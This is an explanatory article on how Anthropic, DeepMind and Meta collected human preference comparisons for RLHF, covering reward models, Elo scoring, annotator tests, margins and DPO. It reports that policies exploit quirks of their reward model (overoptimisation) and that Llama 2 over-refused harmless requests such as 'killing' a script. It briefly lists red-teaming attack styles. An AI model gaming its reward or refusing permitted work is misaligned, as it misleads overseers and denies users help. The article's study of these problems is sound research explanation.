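To compare two models, the researchers had each write one of the two answers at every turn, and counted each choice as a win. They then converted the wins into Elo scores, a rating system best known from chess. If model A has a score of E(A) and model B a score of E(B), the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A's answer is

1/(1 + 10^(−(E(A) − E(B))/400)).

An Elo lead of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of 64%, and a lead of 174 points to 73%. The Elo formula is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, with one point of reward equal to about 174 Elo points. Elo scores put models from different weeks on a single scale even if annotators never compared some of them directly. The researchers also added these comparisons to the training data.

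However, a single scale can mislead, because if A leads B by two points of reward and B leads C by two, A may lead C by less than four. Results also depend on the prompts. Anthropic hired professional writers to compose ideal conversations with an assistant, and had annotators compare the writers' answers with its models'. Annotators preferred the model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness to the writers 56% of the time, and the model trained only for helpfulness 51% of the time. The helpfulness-only model had ranked higher in ordinary helpfulness conversations. Anthropic presumed that the writers' prompts differed from the ones annotators usually wrote, and described many of them as "softball questions".

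### How much the updates helped

Annotators clearly preferred the weekly-updated policies to RLHF policies trained only on the comparisons from the first two sources. Bai and colleagues noted that this test was unfair, because the updated policies had about 20% more data. Their PPO runs also passed over each sample four times instead of once, which generally made training more stable, and their reward model had a context window twice as long. The group of annotators had changed during the project too, and the researchers thought its quality had probably improved.

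The researchers therefore ran a controlled comparison on helpfulness alone. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's answers and another on the same number of comparisons, with about 15,000 from each of the three sources. They then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model with identical settings. Annotators compared snapshots from the two runs and clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on the mixture.

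This is better evidence for collecting new comparisons than anything in OpenAI's projects, because neither the amount of data nor the training settings can explain the result. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates. A third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, which involved no updated policy, and there was no run with only the first two sources. The experiment also didn't compare five weekly updates with a single large one, and the later comparisons may have come from better annotators. Dong and colleagues wrote in 2024 that iterative online training was widely reported to beat training on a fixed dataset by a large margin. By then Meta had used its own version of the cycle for Llama 2.

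Judging the answers became harder as the models improved. The final reward model chose correctly on 74% of held-out comparisons of answers from the starting model, 70% of those from rejection sampling and 67% of those from the updated policies. It also scored the updated policies' answers highest, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the data was getting better. This is weak evidence by itself, because it had trained those policies to score highly with earlier reward models built from much of the same data.

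Even with weekly updates, the reward model overestimated how much the policies improved. The researchers converted its scores during the final training runs into Elo points and compared these with the Elo scores from annotators' choices. The policies improved a good deal, but much less than the reward model predicted. Part of the gap arose because the policy wrote only the last answer in a conversation during training, after other models had produced the rest, while the models that annotators tested wrote every answer. Scoring the annotators' actual conversations removed a significant part of the gap, but the reward model's estimate was still too high.

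### A check with two reward models

Testing every snapshot with annotators is slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues also looked for a way to detect overoptimisation without them. They randomly split the comparisons from the first two sources in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and scored the policies' answers with the other.

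At first the two reward models agreed closely. After about 150,000 training samples they began to diverge, and the one used for training gave higher scores. From then on, part of the apparent improvement came from quirks of that reward model. Larger reward models were more robust to this problem. The researchers repeated the test with policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that policies trained against small reward models eventually did poorly when the largest reward model scored them.

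The test can find only errors that the two reward models don't share. Both learned from the same annotators' judgments of the same models, so if annotators liked invented web links, both would probably reward them. A sound reward model should therefore pass the test, but passing doesn't prove that a reward model is sound. The researchers also limited answers in these runs to 32 tokens, or perhaps two dozen words, and longer answers may give a policy more errors to exploit.

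In the same runs, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy for much of training, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times the divergence. The paper's explanation is that KL divergence starts at zero and cannot go below it, so for a small change of size δ in the policy, it grows like δ². The reward grows like δ, because the initial policy was not at a peak of the reward. The gain in reward is therefore proportional to the square root of the divergence as long as the policy stays fairly close to its starting point.

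### Sparrow's written rules

Anthropic's annotators had to choose a worse answer to explore harmful behaviour, but those at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did not. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained a chat model called Sparrow, and they too collected data repeatedly from improved models. They wrote 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". An annotator saw one rule, tried to get the model to break it, and then reported whether it had. In a separate task, annotators chose the best of several answers. The researchers trained two kinds of reward model on these judgements, one to predict preferences and the other to predict the chance that an answer had broken a given rule.

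To test whether specific rules helped, Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 conversations. In about half of them, annotators targeted one specific rule, and in the rest they targeted a general rule against harmful statements. Other annotators then rated all the conversations against every rule. They agreed more about whether the model had broken any of the specific rules (0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than about whether it had broken the general one (0.37). Specific rules also directed annotators to problems they might not have thought of, such as financial advice. But annotators who targeted the general rule found at least 19 conversations with harms that none of the specific rules covered.

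DeepMind trained its annotators more formally than Anthropic did. They were native English speakers in the United Kingdom with at least an undergraduate degree, and they completed five to ten practice tasks with explained answers. DeepMind used preferences and rule ratings only from people who passed at least 75% of the comprehension checks. Even so, agreement on the best of three answers was 67%, compared with 33% for guessing, and the researchers considered this fairly low.

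When annotators tried to make the finished model break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. It improved little or not at all on some rules, including those against stereotypes, insults and medical advice. Glaese and colleagues thought this was partly because they had collected less data on these rules out of concern for the annotators' well-being.

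## Llama 2 and its fourteen weekly batches, 2023

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a family of language models that most developers could download and use commercially, including chat models trained with RLHF. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *LLAMA 2* that annotators delivered 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. That was nearly nine times as many comparisons as Anthropic had collected for its 2022 assistant. Meta used them to train five successive versions of the policy, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Each round therefore covered several batches on average, although the paper doesn't list which batches went into which version.

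### Fewer written answers, more comparisons

Many of Meta's researchers at first expected example answers to be more useful than comparisons. They collected 27,540 examples for SFT, then closely compared 180 of them with answers from the resulting model. The model's answers were often about as good as the annotators', so they shifted annotation effort to comparisons.

Thomas Scialom, one of the project's leaders, explained why this worked better than he had expected in an interview for the Super Data Science Podcast, *Llama 2, Toolformer and BLOOM* (2023). Annotators compare two answers much faster than they write one, so a developer can collect far more data. They can also recognise answers better than any they could write. "I can tell you which poem I prefer, I can't write them," he said. A model that learns from written answers imitates the careless ones along with the good ones, whereas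 comparisons move it towards the best of its own answers. The argument depends on annotators recognising quality. That is plausible for poems, but Anthropic's annotators had often preferred answers with web links that didn't work.

### Writing a prompt and choosing an answer

Meta's annotators wrote their own prompts, as Anthropic's had. Each annotator saw two answers, had to choose one, and then marked the choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". OpenAI's longer rankings gave more comparisons per prompt, but Meta used pairs because it wanted as many different prompts as possible. Conversations averaged 3.9 turns.

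The two answers came from different variants of the model, and Meta also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 80% and another 20%. At temperature 1 it picks them at those rates. At temperature 0.5 it picks the more likely word 94% of the time, and at temperature 2 only 67% of the time. Varying both the model and the temperature makes annotators less likely to have to choose between two nearly identical answers.

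Collecting safety preferences was a separate task with its own instructions. Annotators wrote prompts they thought would provoke an unsafe answer. The instructions listed risk categories, such as criminal activity, hateful content and unqualified medical advice, and styles of attack, such as false premises, role play and misspelling. Annotators then chose the safest answer, whereas those in Anthropic's red-teaming task chose the more harmful one.

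Annotators also recorded whether each answer was safe. In 18% of the safety comparisons only the chosen answer was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was. Meta left out every comparison in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it assumed that people prefer safer answers. It didn't report how many it left out. Some of these choices were presumably mistakes, but others may have been objections to needless refusals, and the reward models could not learn from those objections.

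### Larger batches and harder prompts

| Batch | Comparisons | Average turns per conversation | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 4.4 | 159 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 3.9 | 183 |
| 8 | 95,235 | 3.6 | 212 |
| 11 | 136,868 | 3.8 | 251 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 4.3 | 259 |

The batches grew because Meta kept adding annotators and because experienced annotators worked faster. The first seven batches contain 20% of the comparisons and the last three contain 45%, so the final reward models were trained mostly on comparisons collected late in the project. Interconnects' *Llama 2*, Lambert's newsletter post from the time of the release, estimates the cost at market rates. Even after a correction, the post gives more than $8 million in one place and about $25 million in another, or very roughly $6 to $18 per comparison.

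Answers became 63% longer between the first batch and the last. Harder prompts may have needed longer answers, or the reward models may have scored longer answers higher, as in the example from Gao and colleagues. The paper doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Meta deliberately made the prompts harder over time by asking annotators to start with relatively simple prompts, then move on to more complex ones and to skills the model did not yet have. As evidence, Touvron and colleagues show that answers to prompts from later batches received lower scores from a reward model. Scores on different prompts are not strictly comparable, but the researchers also had three annotators rate individual answers from 1 to 7, and average reward model scores rose with those ratings. The decline is therefore reasonable evidence that the prompts became harder.

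### Four tests for annotators

Candidates had to pass four tests before Meta accepted them:

| Test | Task | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, in 50 minutes | 90% on the first part, then an average score of 4 on the other two |
| 2 | 42 questions on sensitive topics and on ranking answers, including two answers to write | Agreement with Meta's criteria on 80% of questions, and 4 out of 5 for the written answers |
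| 3 | 31 questions on grading answers and ranking answers to the same prompt | Agreement with the team on more than 26 questions |
| 4 | Written answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts | An average score above 4 |

The pass mark for the third test works out at 27 questions out of 31, or 87%, well above OpenAI's soft cutoff for InstructGPT. Meta's questions presumably had fairly clear answers, or few candidates would have passed. The test is therefore a poor guide to how annotators handled close pairs, which became more common as the policy improved.

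It is also uncertain which annotators took the tests. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of the documentation of six model families, concludes that Meta's tests concern written answers and argues that outsiders can't tell whether they also applied to annotators who made comparisons. The Llama 2 paper's wording suggests that they did, at least in part. It says the tests were used to select people for Meta's "different data collection tasks", and two of the tests include ranking answers.

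Chalkidis has a stronger case about quality control after hiring. Meta's content managers approved, corrected or rejected annotations. Their criteria included grammar and whether an answer followed the prompt, which make sense for written answers but not for a choice between two answers from a model. The Llama 2 paper describes no equivalent review of comparisons. It also doesn't say how many annotators Meta had or where they lived, and it gives no agreement rate for the comparisons used in training. It says only that annotators agreed more often when the two answers were clearly different.

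### One reward model for helpfulness, another for safety

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, whereas Anthropic had trained one model on both kinds of comparison. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks how the masterminds of a Ponzi scheme set it up, and the model explains the steps. On a scale from 0 to 1, this answer scored 0.98 from the helpfulness model and 0.21 from the safety model. A single reward model would have to learn both which answers are useful and which prompts are attacks, and Meta's researchers thought these two aims might interfere with each other.

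Meta started both reward models from a version of the chat model so that they would have the same knowledge as the policy. A reward model with less knowledge might reward invented facts. Meta then trained each one for one pass over a mixture of its own comparisons and public datasets, including Anthropic's. The safety model's mixture was 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data. The helpfulness data particularly improved the safety model's accuracy on pairs where both answers were safe.

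A comparison shows which answer is safer, but not whether either is acceptable. Meta therefore added a term to the safety model's loss that used the annotators' safety labels to train the model to separate safe answers from unsafe ones. The model then scored 90.4% of unsafe answers below 0.5, up from 73.0%. Its accuracy on comparisons rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, so the term mainly improved its scoring of single answers, which is what training the policy requires.

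Having separate helpfulness and safety models helped more on helpfulness comparisons than on safety comparisons. On helpfulness, the helpfulness model was right 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On safety, the safety model was right 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. When the researchers asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, which answer was better, it chose correctly about 58% of the time on both kinds of comparison.

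### Why average accuracy can fall

Meta's helpfulness model predicted the choices of Anthropic's annotators more accurately (72.0%) than those of Meta's own annotators. This can happen because accuracy depends heavily on how different the two answers are. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from every batch as test data and reported accuracy separately for each preference strength. The table gives the helpfulness model's actual accuracy and two invented mixes of comparisons.

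| Preference strength | Accuracy | Share in an early test set (invented) | Share in a late test set (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 30% | 10% |
| Better | 67.5% | 30% | 20% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 20% | 35% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 20% | 35% |
| **Average accuracy** | | **67.6%** | **62.0%** |

Average accuracy falls by more than five points although the reward model is the same. Meta's comparisons did shift in this direction as the policy improved. Annotators more often faced two good answers, and the share of "negligibly better / unsure" choices rose sharply while that of "significantly better" fell. The paper shows this in a chart without giving the numbers. Meta's real average of 63.2% is closer to the late mix's average. The same effect may explain part of the drop in accuracy that Anthropic saw on its updated policies' answers.

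To avoid being misled, a developer can report accuracy separately for each preference strength or average those accuracies with fixed weights. Both methods work only if annotators keep using the labels in the same way. Meta's annotators may have started calling smaller differences "significantly better", much as ratings drifted in OpenAI's 2019 project.

The shift also means later comparisons were individually less informative, but Meta's larger batches more than made up for this. If the share of "significantly better" choices had fallen from 30% to 10% between the first batch and the last, their number would still have grown from about 1,700 to about 25,000. Meta also trained reward models of several sizes on the growing dataset. Accuracy was still improving when collection ended, and larger models did better with the same amount of data.

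### Preference strength in the loss

OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their reward models on the direction of each choice alone. Meta also used preference strength, by adding a margin m to the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

The margin is larger for stronger preferences. If the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 2.13 with a margin of 3. With that margin, the chosen answer has to be four points ahead for the loss to fall to 0.31. Training therefore pushes the two scores further apart when the annotator saw a bigger difference.

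Meta tried two sets of margins on the helpfulness model. From the strongest preference to the weakest, the small margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the large ones were 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons | No margin | Small margins | Large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
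| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| Average | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The gains are small. With 1,000 comparisons from each of 14 batches, the test set would have had at most 14,000, so the standard error of each average would be at least 0.4 points. The differences between the three models are somewhat more reliable than this suggests, because all three were tested on the same pairs. The clearest gain, 1.6 points, was on "significantly better" pairs, and Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the policy.

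As a side effect, margins pushed scores towards the extremes, splitting answers into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, and the large margins did this more. The researchers warned that PPO can be sensitive to such changes in the distribution of rewards. A margin also breaks the Bradley–Terry link between the score gap and the probability of a choice.

Lambert writes that using preference strength in training has not become standard practice, and that Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank with scale. Researchers have continued to work on the idea. A fixed margin treats all preferences rated "significantly better" as equally strong. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) proposes asking which of two preferences is stronger, even if they come from different prompts. Training then uses the score gap in the weaker pair as the margin for the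 stronger pair.

### From RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5

Meta trained the versions up to V4 with rejection sampling alone, using the most recent policy and the best reward model at the time. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated the samples. Meta trained the smaller chat models on its highest-scoring answers, which saved computation and passed on some of the larger model's ability.

The sampling temperature had to change between rounds. A higher temperature produces more varied answers, which raises the chance that one of them is very good, but one that is too high produces poor answers. After RLHF, the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 answers was between 1.2 and 1.3. Keeping the previous round's temperature may therefore make the best answer worse for the same number of samples.

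Through V3, each version learned only from samples written by the version before it. The policy improved overall but lost some skills. By reading its answers, the researchers noticed that V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. From then on, they added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data. They report that this considerably improved performance and solved the problem, but they give no figures for the loss or the recovery.

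Touvron and colleagues call the problem forgetting and leave its cause open. The skill probably disappeared from the training data. New training is unlikely to have overwritten it, which is what forgetting usually means in machine learning, because each new version started again from the base model. If V2 seldom wrote good rhymes, or the reward model seldom picked them, V3 had few to learn from. Adding older samples would restore them, but the model would then train partly on answers from weaker policies. Anthropic's restarted policies did not depend on the previous version's samples, because PPO trained them on their own answers.

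After V4, Meta used both methods, first fine-tuning on the best samples and then running PPO on the result. PPO needs a single reward for each answer, so Meta had to combine its two reward models. If Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to provoke an unsafe answer, or if the safety score was below 0.15, the reward came from the safety model. Otherwise it came from the helpfulness model. On Meta's test data, 89% of the answers below that threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. The Ponzi scheme answer had a safety score of 0.21, so unless Meta had tagged the prompt, PPO would have rewarded the answer for its helpfulness score of 0.98.

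Meta ran PPO for 200 to 400 steps of 512 answers each, with a KL penalty, and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. A run took 18 to 37 hours for the largest model, at about 330 seconds per step. Collecting a batch of preference data took a week, so annotation probably limited the pace of the rounds more than PPO did.

### How Meta judged each version

Meta used five kinds of comparison to decide whether a new version was better. Only some of them have published results.

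| Judge | What it compared | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's latest reward models | Each version with ChatGPT | Win rate above 50% on helpfulness and safety after V3 |
| A general reward model trained on varied public data | Its scores with those of Meta's reward models | No divergence, but no figures |
| GPT-4 | Each version with ChatGPT | Win rate above 60% for the latest version |
| Three annotators per pair | The finished models with other developers' models | Against ChatGPT, the largest model won 36% and tied 31.5% |
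| Annotators working on the next batch | The new version with the previous one | No figures |

Scores from the latest reward models were the easiest to obtain, so Meta used them to choose among candidates within a round. They were also the least independent measure, because these models shared data, and probably errors, with the ones that trained the policy. To reveal such errors, Meta also scored candidates with a general reward model trained on public datasets, much as Anthropic had used two reward models trained on separate halves of its data. Meta's check was stronger than Anthropic's in one respect, because the public datasets came from different annotators judging different models' answers. But Meta had also used public datasets to train its own reward models, so the check was not fully independent. Touvron and colleagues suggest that frequent updates may have kept the scores from diverging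 from human preferences, but they did not test this by running the project without updates.

GPT-4 was more favourable to Llama 2 than people were. Annotators gave Llama 2 a win rate of about 53% against ChatGPT, leaving out ties, while GPT-4 gave it more than 60%. The two evaluations used different prompts, so the gap may not be due to the judges alone. When the researchers removed ChatGPT's standing instructions, the share of prompts that Llama 2 won with annotators rose from 36% to 44%. None of the annotators' roughly 4,000 prompts covered coding or reasoning.

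Meta measured agreement among the three annotators with Gwet's AC2, a statistic that corrects for chance and gives partial credit for close ratings. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. On helpfulness, it ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. It was lowest when the two models were about equally good, as Llama 2 and ChatGPT were, and highest when one was clearly better. Agreement on safety was much higher, averaging 0.92 for Llama 2's answers, partly because few of them broke the rules. Agreement was lower for models that broke the rules more often.

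For the last check, the researchers drew answers from both the old and the new version when annotators started the next batch. Each comparison between the two versions produced training data and also tested the new version. If the new version wins 550 of 1,000 such comparisons, its win rate is 55%, with a 95% margin of error of about three points. The test adds almost no work and uses prompts that neither version has trained on. It also gives annotators more varied pairs, although half of the answers in those pairs no longer come from the current policy.

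Only this one of the five checks had people directly compare successive versions, and its results would have shown how much each round added. Lambert notes that the need for comparisons from the current family of models is not well documented, and that people often point to projects such as Llama 2, where several stages of RLHF proved useful. Llama 2's evidence for this is mostly rising scores from reward models and GPT-4. Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy can quickly decline without comparisons from current models, but they don't measure the decline. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that someone still needed to publish what happened to the data and training at each step.

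Meta published more about progress on safety. More than 350 people took part in red-teaming, including specialists in areas such as cybersecurity and election fraud. They repeated the exercise as new versions appeared. Successful attacks per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 for the 7-billion-parameter model. On average, each new version resisted 90% of the prompts that had succeeded in earlier exercises.

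Average scores could still miss a narrow loss, as they had with rhyme. The researchers trained six models on about 900,000 helpfulness examples each, adding between none and all of their roughly 100,000 safety examples. With more safety data, safety scores rose and the average helpfulness score stayed level, but the models refused more harmless requests. The model trained on all the safety data wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called "Christmas Crack". After the release, Scialom told the Super Data Science Podcast that the two main complaints were excessive caution and weak coding. Users reported, for example, that the model refused to help them "kill" a computer script. Scialom said he preferred to start too safe and relax the limits in later releases.

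## Llama 3 and its six rounds, 2024

Users of Llama 2 had complained that it was too cautious and weak at coding, and Meta worked on both problems for Llama 3. It released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024 and a version with 405 billion parameters in July. That month, Scialom told the Latent Space podcast that his team had collected no annotations for code, reasoning or multilingual tasks for Llama 2, and that Llama 3 covered all three. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on the July models, describes six rounds of collecting comparisons and training on them. The procedure came largely from Llama 2, but Meta used the comparisons more selectively and asked annotators to improve answers as well as choose between them.

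The dataset was probably much larger than Llama 2's, though Meta didn't publish the number of comparisons. Meta's April model card lists "over 10M human-annotated examples" without separating comparisons from other kinds. Lambert estimated in Interconnects, partly from rumours, that Meta had spent at least $10 to $20 million on preference data. At the rough price of $6 to $18 per comparison implied by his Llama 2 estimates, that would buy between 0.6 and 3.3 million comparisons. Either Meta spent much more than that, or many of the ten million examples weren't comparisons.

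### Two answers and sometimes a third

After each round, Meta deployed several models for annotation, trained on different data and by different methods, so one might be better at code and another at conversation. Two of them answered each prompt. For image tasks, Meta drew the answers from a pool of its best recent models and renewed the pool every week, so annotators could judge improved models before a round ended.

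The annotator chose an answer and marked preference strength on the same four levels as for Llama 2, except that the lowest was now called "marginally better". Meta then encouraged annotators to improve the chosen answer, either by editing it or by telling the model what to fix. An edited answer ranked above the chosen one, which ranked above the rejected one. Anthropic had recorded a few edits in the same way in 2022. Meta made editing a regular step, though it doesn't report how often annotators did it.

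Scialom explained on Latent Space that annotators sometimes face two very bad answers, especially to coding requests. If both programs crash, preferring the one with fewer bugs moves the policy towards a program that still crashes, whereas a corrected version gives it a working program to learn from. Scialom saw such corrections as a way to combine SFT and RLHF.

Later work gives this reasoning some support. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that improving the chosen answers while holding the rejected ones fixed consistently produced better policies, but that varying only the rejected answers changed little. In their idealised theory, DPO cannot make a good answer more likely if it never appears in the comparisons. Editing can supply such answers. But Meta describes the three-way ranking only in connection with the reward model, and doesn't say whether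 edited answers also served as chosen answers in DPO. It also published no comparison with a model trained without edits.

Editing takes time that annotators could spend on more comparisons, so Meta made it optional for image tasks. It still asked for edits because small inaccuracies matter more in those tasks. When annotators taught the model to use tools such as a search engine, they judged each message separately and edited a candidate only if both had major problems.

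### Keeping only clear preferences

Meta then retrained the reward model. It dropped Llama 2's margin for preference strength because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the margin helped less as the dataset grew.

Meta now used preference strength as a filter. It trained the reward model and the policy only on pairs in which the annotator had rated the chosen answer "significantly better" or "better", and discarded pairs rated "slightly better" or "marginally better".

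This rule can discard a larger share of comparisons with each round. As Llama 2 improved, its annotators expressed strong preferences less often. Meta doesn't report the shares for Llama 3, but if, hypothetically, the two stronger labels fell from 60% of comparisons in an early round to 30% in a late one, Meta would have discarded 40% at first and 70% later. Harder prompts may have slowed the decline by making the models' answers differ more.

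Two later studies suggest that the rule makes sense for DPO. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) selected answers by how far their reward scores lay from the average. With chosen answers two standard deviations above the average and rejected answers one above, a small Llama 3 model reached a length-adjusted win rate of 34.63%. Pairs with wider gaps did significantly better, but even the worst pairs didn't leave the model below its starting point.

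Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, likewise found that DPO worked best on pairs with large gaps and worst on pairs with small ones, using 5,000 pairs of each kind. After running DPO on the clearer pairs, they fine-tuned the policy on the chosen answers from the close pairs, which improved it further. Meta might therefore have benefited from fine-tuning on the chosen answers in its discarded pairs.

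Both studies used scores from models, and a small gap between two scores is not the same as a person's hesitation between two answers. Neither study tested the effect on a reward model, where discarding close pairs may be riskier because Meta's reward model was then used to pick the best of many answers from a single policy, and those answers often differ only slightly. Meta published no test of the reward model or the policy with the weaker comparisons included.

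### Rejection sampling, SFT and DPO

For each prompt from the annotators, Meta typically drew 10 to 30 answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest. By the best-of-n formula, this selection shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of only 1.4 to 2.4. The answers usually came from the previous round's best policy or from the version that was best at a particular skill. Choosing versions by skill may have helped prevent regressions like the one in Llama 2's third version, which had become worse at rhyming.

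Meta fine-tuned the pre-trained model on the winning answers, other machine-written examples and a small amount of human-written data. The first round had no Llama 3 policy to sample from. Scialom's team used the last version of Llama 2 to answer the prompts because he expected annotators to write worse answers.

Most of the training text came from models, so patterns in their output could carry over from one round to the next. In the early rounds Meta noticed too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, and wrote rules to remove or rebalance them. It also rated quality automatically in two ways. It counted examples in the top quarter of reward model scores as good, and it used a Llama 3 model to grade examples against set criteria. The two ratings often differed. Meta kept an example if either rating was high, because this found the most good examples in an internal test.

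Meta then trained the policy with DPO. In its announcement of the April models, Meta (2024) had listed both PPO and DPO. It chose DPO for the July models because it needed less computation and did better, especially on tests of following precise instructions. Lambert thought PPO-like methods could ultimately perform better and that teams chose DPO mainly for simplicity. He quoted a member of the Llama 3 team who said the simple loop had performed best and let people work on coding, mathematics and other skills in parallel.

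The DPO loss depends only on how training changes the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected answer's, so it can fall even when the policy becomes less likely to write the answer people preferred. Suppose training halves the probability of the chosen answer and cuts that of the rejected answer to a tenth. The ratio between them rises fivefold, and with Meta's β of 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62. To penalise such a drop in the chosen answer's probability, Meta added the ordinary SFT loss on that answer, multiplied by 0.2. It also left formatting markers out of the DPO loss. Because the same markers occur in both answers, DPO was pushing their probability up and down at once, and the policy sometimes repeated itself at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly.

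Meta also averaged the weights of models trained with different data or settings at the reward model, SFT and DPO stages. Meta reports no results of this averaging for the language models, but in SFT for image tasks, the averaged models consistently beat the best single model.

### Old comparisons for the reward model, recent ones for the policy

In each round, Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far that had passed the filter. For DPO, it used mainly the latest batches for each skill. For example, an annotator in round 2 might ask how compound interest works and rate an answer with correct arithmetic "better" than one with a mistake. In round 5, another annotator might ask for a week of family meals, get two sound plans, and rate one "slightly better" because its tone is warmer. The table shows how these two comparisons, and a new one from round 6, are used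 in that round.

| Comparison | Reward model in round 6 | SFT in round 6 | DPO in round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Better", round 2 | Yes | Prompt only, with a newly sampled answer | Normally no, because it is old |
| "Slightly better", round 5 | No | Possibly the prompt, with a newly sampled answer | No, because the preference is weak |
| "Better", round 6 | Yes | Prompt only, with a newly sampled answer | Yes |

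The compound interest pair remains useful to the reward model because wrong arithmetic is still a fault in round 6, whichever model makes the mistake. A reward model also has to recognise bad answers, and early rounds supply plenty of them. DPO instead changes the policy's probabilities of writing those two answers, both of which came from weaker models. By round 6 the policy may be unlikely to write either, so it would learn to prefer one outdated answer to another. Meta explains only the DPO side, saying that recent comparisons conform better to what the policy now writes.

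Neither kind of preference training uses the meal plan comparison, even though it is newer. Meta doesn't say whether an edit would have kept it in. If the annotator had greatly improved the warmer plan, the edited version might have formed a clear pair with the rejected answer.

Meta applied the same principle to image tasks, dropping old batches from DPO once they were too unlike the current policy, for example after the underlying pre-trained model changed. It reports no figures on how keeping old comparisons affected the policy. Other researchers have since compared recent and old data in controlled experiments.

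### Specialist models and harder prompts

To collect good comparisons of code, Meta needed a model that wrote code well. It took a copy of the main model partway through pre-training and trained it on another trillion tokens, more than 85% of them code. After its own SFT and DPO, this code expert wrote answers for annotators to judge in the later rounds. A second expert, trained on 90% multilingual text, wrote the answers for non-English comparisons until the main model had finished pre-training. These comparisons were only loosely on-policy, because the experts wrote the answers rather than the main model.

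| Type of comparison | Share of comparisons | Average tokens per prompt | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 82% | 36 | 271 |
| Coding | 7% | 114 | 463 |
| Reasoning and tools | 6% | 47 | 130 |
| Multilingual | 5% | 77 | 421 |

Coding made up a small share of the comparisons but 15% of the SFT examples, and reasoning and tools made up another 21% of the SFT examples. Meta could generate much of this data automatically and check it by running it. It made over 2.7 million synthetic coding examples. Checking mattered because, in early experiments, training the largest model on its own unchecked code didn't improve the model and sometimes made it worse.

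As the model improved, Meta made the prompts more complex in areas where the model lagged. For tool use, annotators first judged single requests, then conversations, and finally tasks with several steps. For mathematics, Meta listed the skills the model was weak in and asked people to write problems that required them.

Prompts and answers were longer than for Llama 2, which Meta takes as a sign that the tasks had become more complex. The average prompt grew from 31 to 45 tokens, but only to 36 for general English prompts. Most of the increase came from the new kinds of task, so length is weak evidence that ordinary prompts became harder.

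### Checking the annotators and the models

Meta assessed the comparisons through quality analysis and human evaluation, then used the results to revise prompts and give annotators "systematic, actionable feedback". It credited some of its biggest improvements to selecting data carefully and checking annotators' work over several rounds. It doesn't describe the feedback or say how many annotators it used or how often they agreed. It gives more detail about safety data. Meta found that its vendors' work could contain errors and inconsistencies, particularly when the policy called for fine distinctions, and built AI-assisted tools to help check it.

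Meta wrote test prompts that its modelling teams could not see, 1,800 for the April release and about 7,000 for July, about 60% of them hard. Annotators compared answers on a seven-point scale. Meta counted only "better" or "much better" as a win, ignoring slight preferences as it had in training. The largest model was roughly level with an early-2024 version of GPT-4 and had mixed results against newer competitors.

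These tests compared finished models, and Meta published no win rates between successive rounds. The closest evidence is a remark that, on image tasks, annotators rated the policy higher after DPO than before it in every iteration. This supports training on comparisons within each round, but a single large round might have produced the same gain. Lambert suspected in Interconnects that companies used several rounds mostly for practical reasons: annotation companies deliver data in instalments, and small training runs reveal problems before all the money is spent. He added that nobody outside the companies knew whether there was a limit to how many rounds would help.

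## Buying preference data from vendors, with NVIDIA's HelpSteer as the main example

Developers usually buy comparisons from vendors such as Scale AI, which recruit and manage annotators. The contract fixes when batches arrive and when they stop, so it largely determines the timing of the rounds.

### A six-week contract

Lambert gives an example of a smaller contract, in which the vendor delivers weekly batches for six weeks and charges about $500,000. This is one practitioner's account. His estimates for Llama 2 imply a price of $6 to $18 per comparison. At that price, $500,000 would buy roughly 28,000 to 83,000 comparisons, or 5,000 to 14,000 a week.

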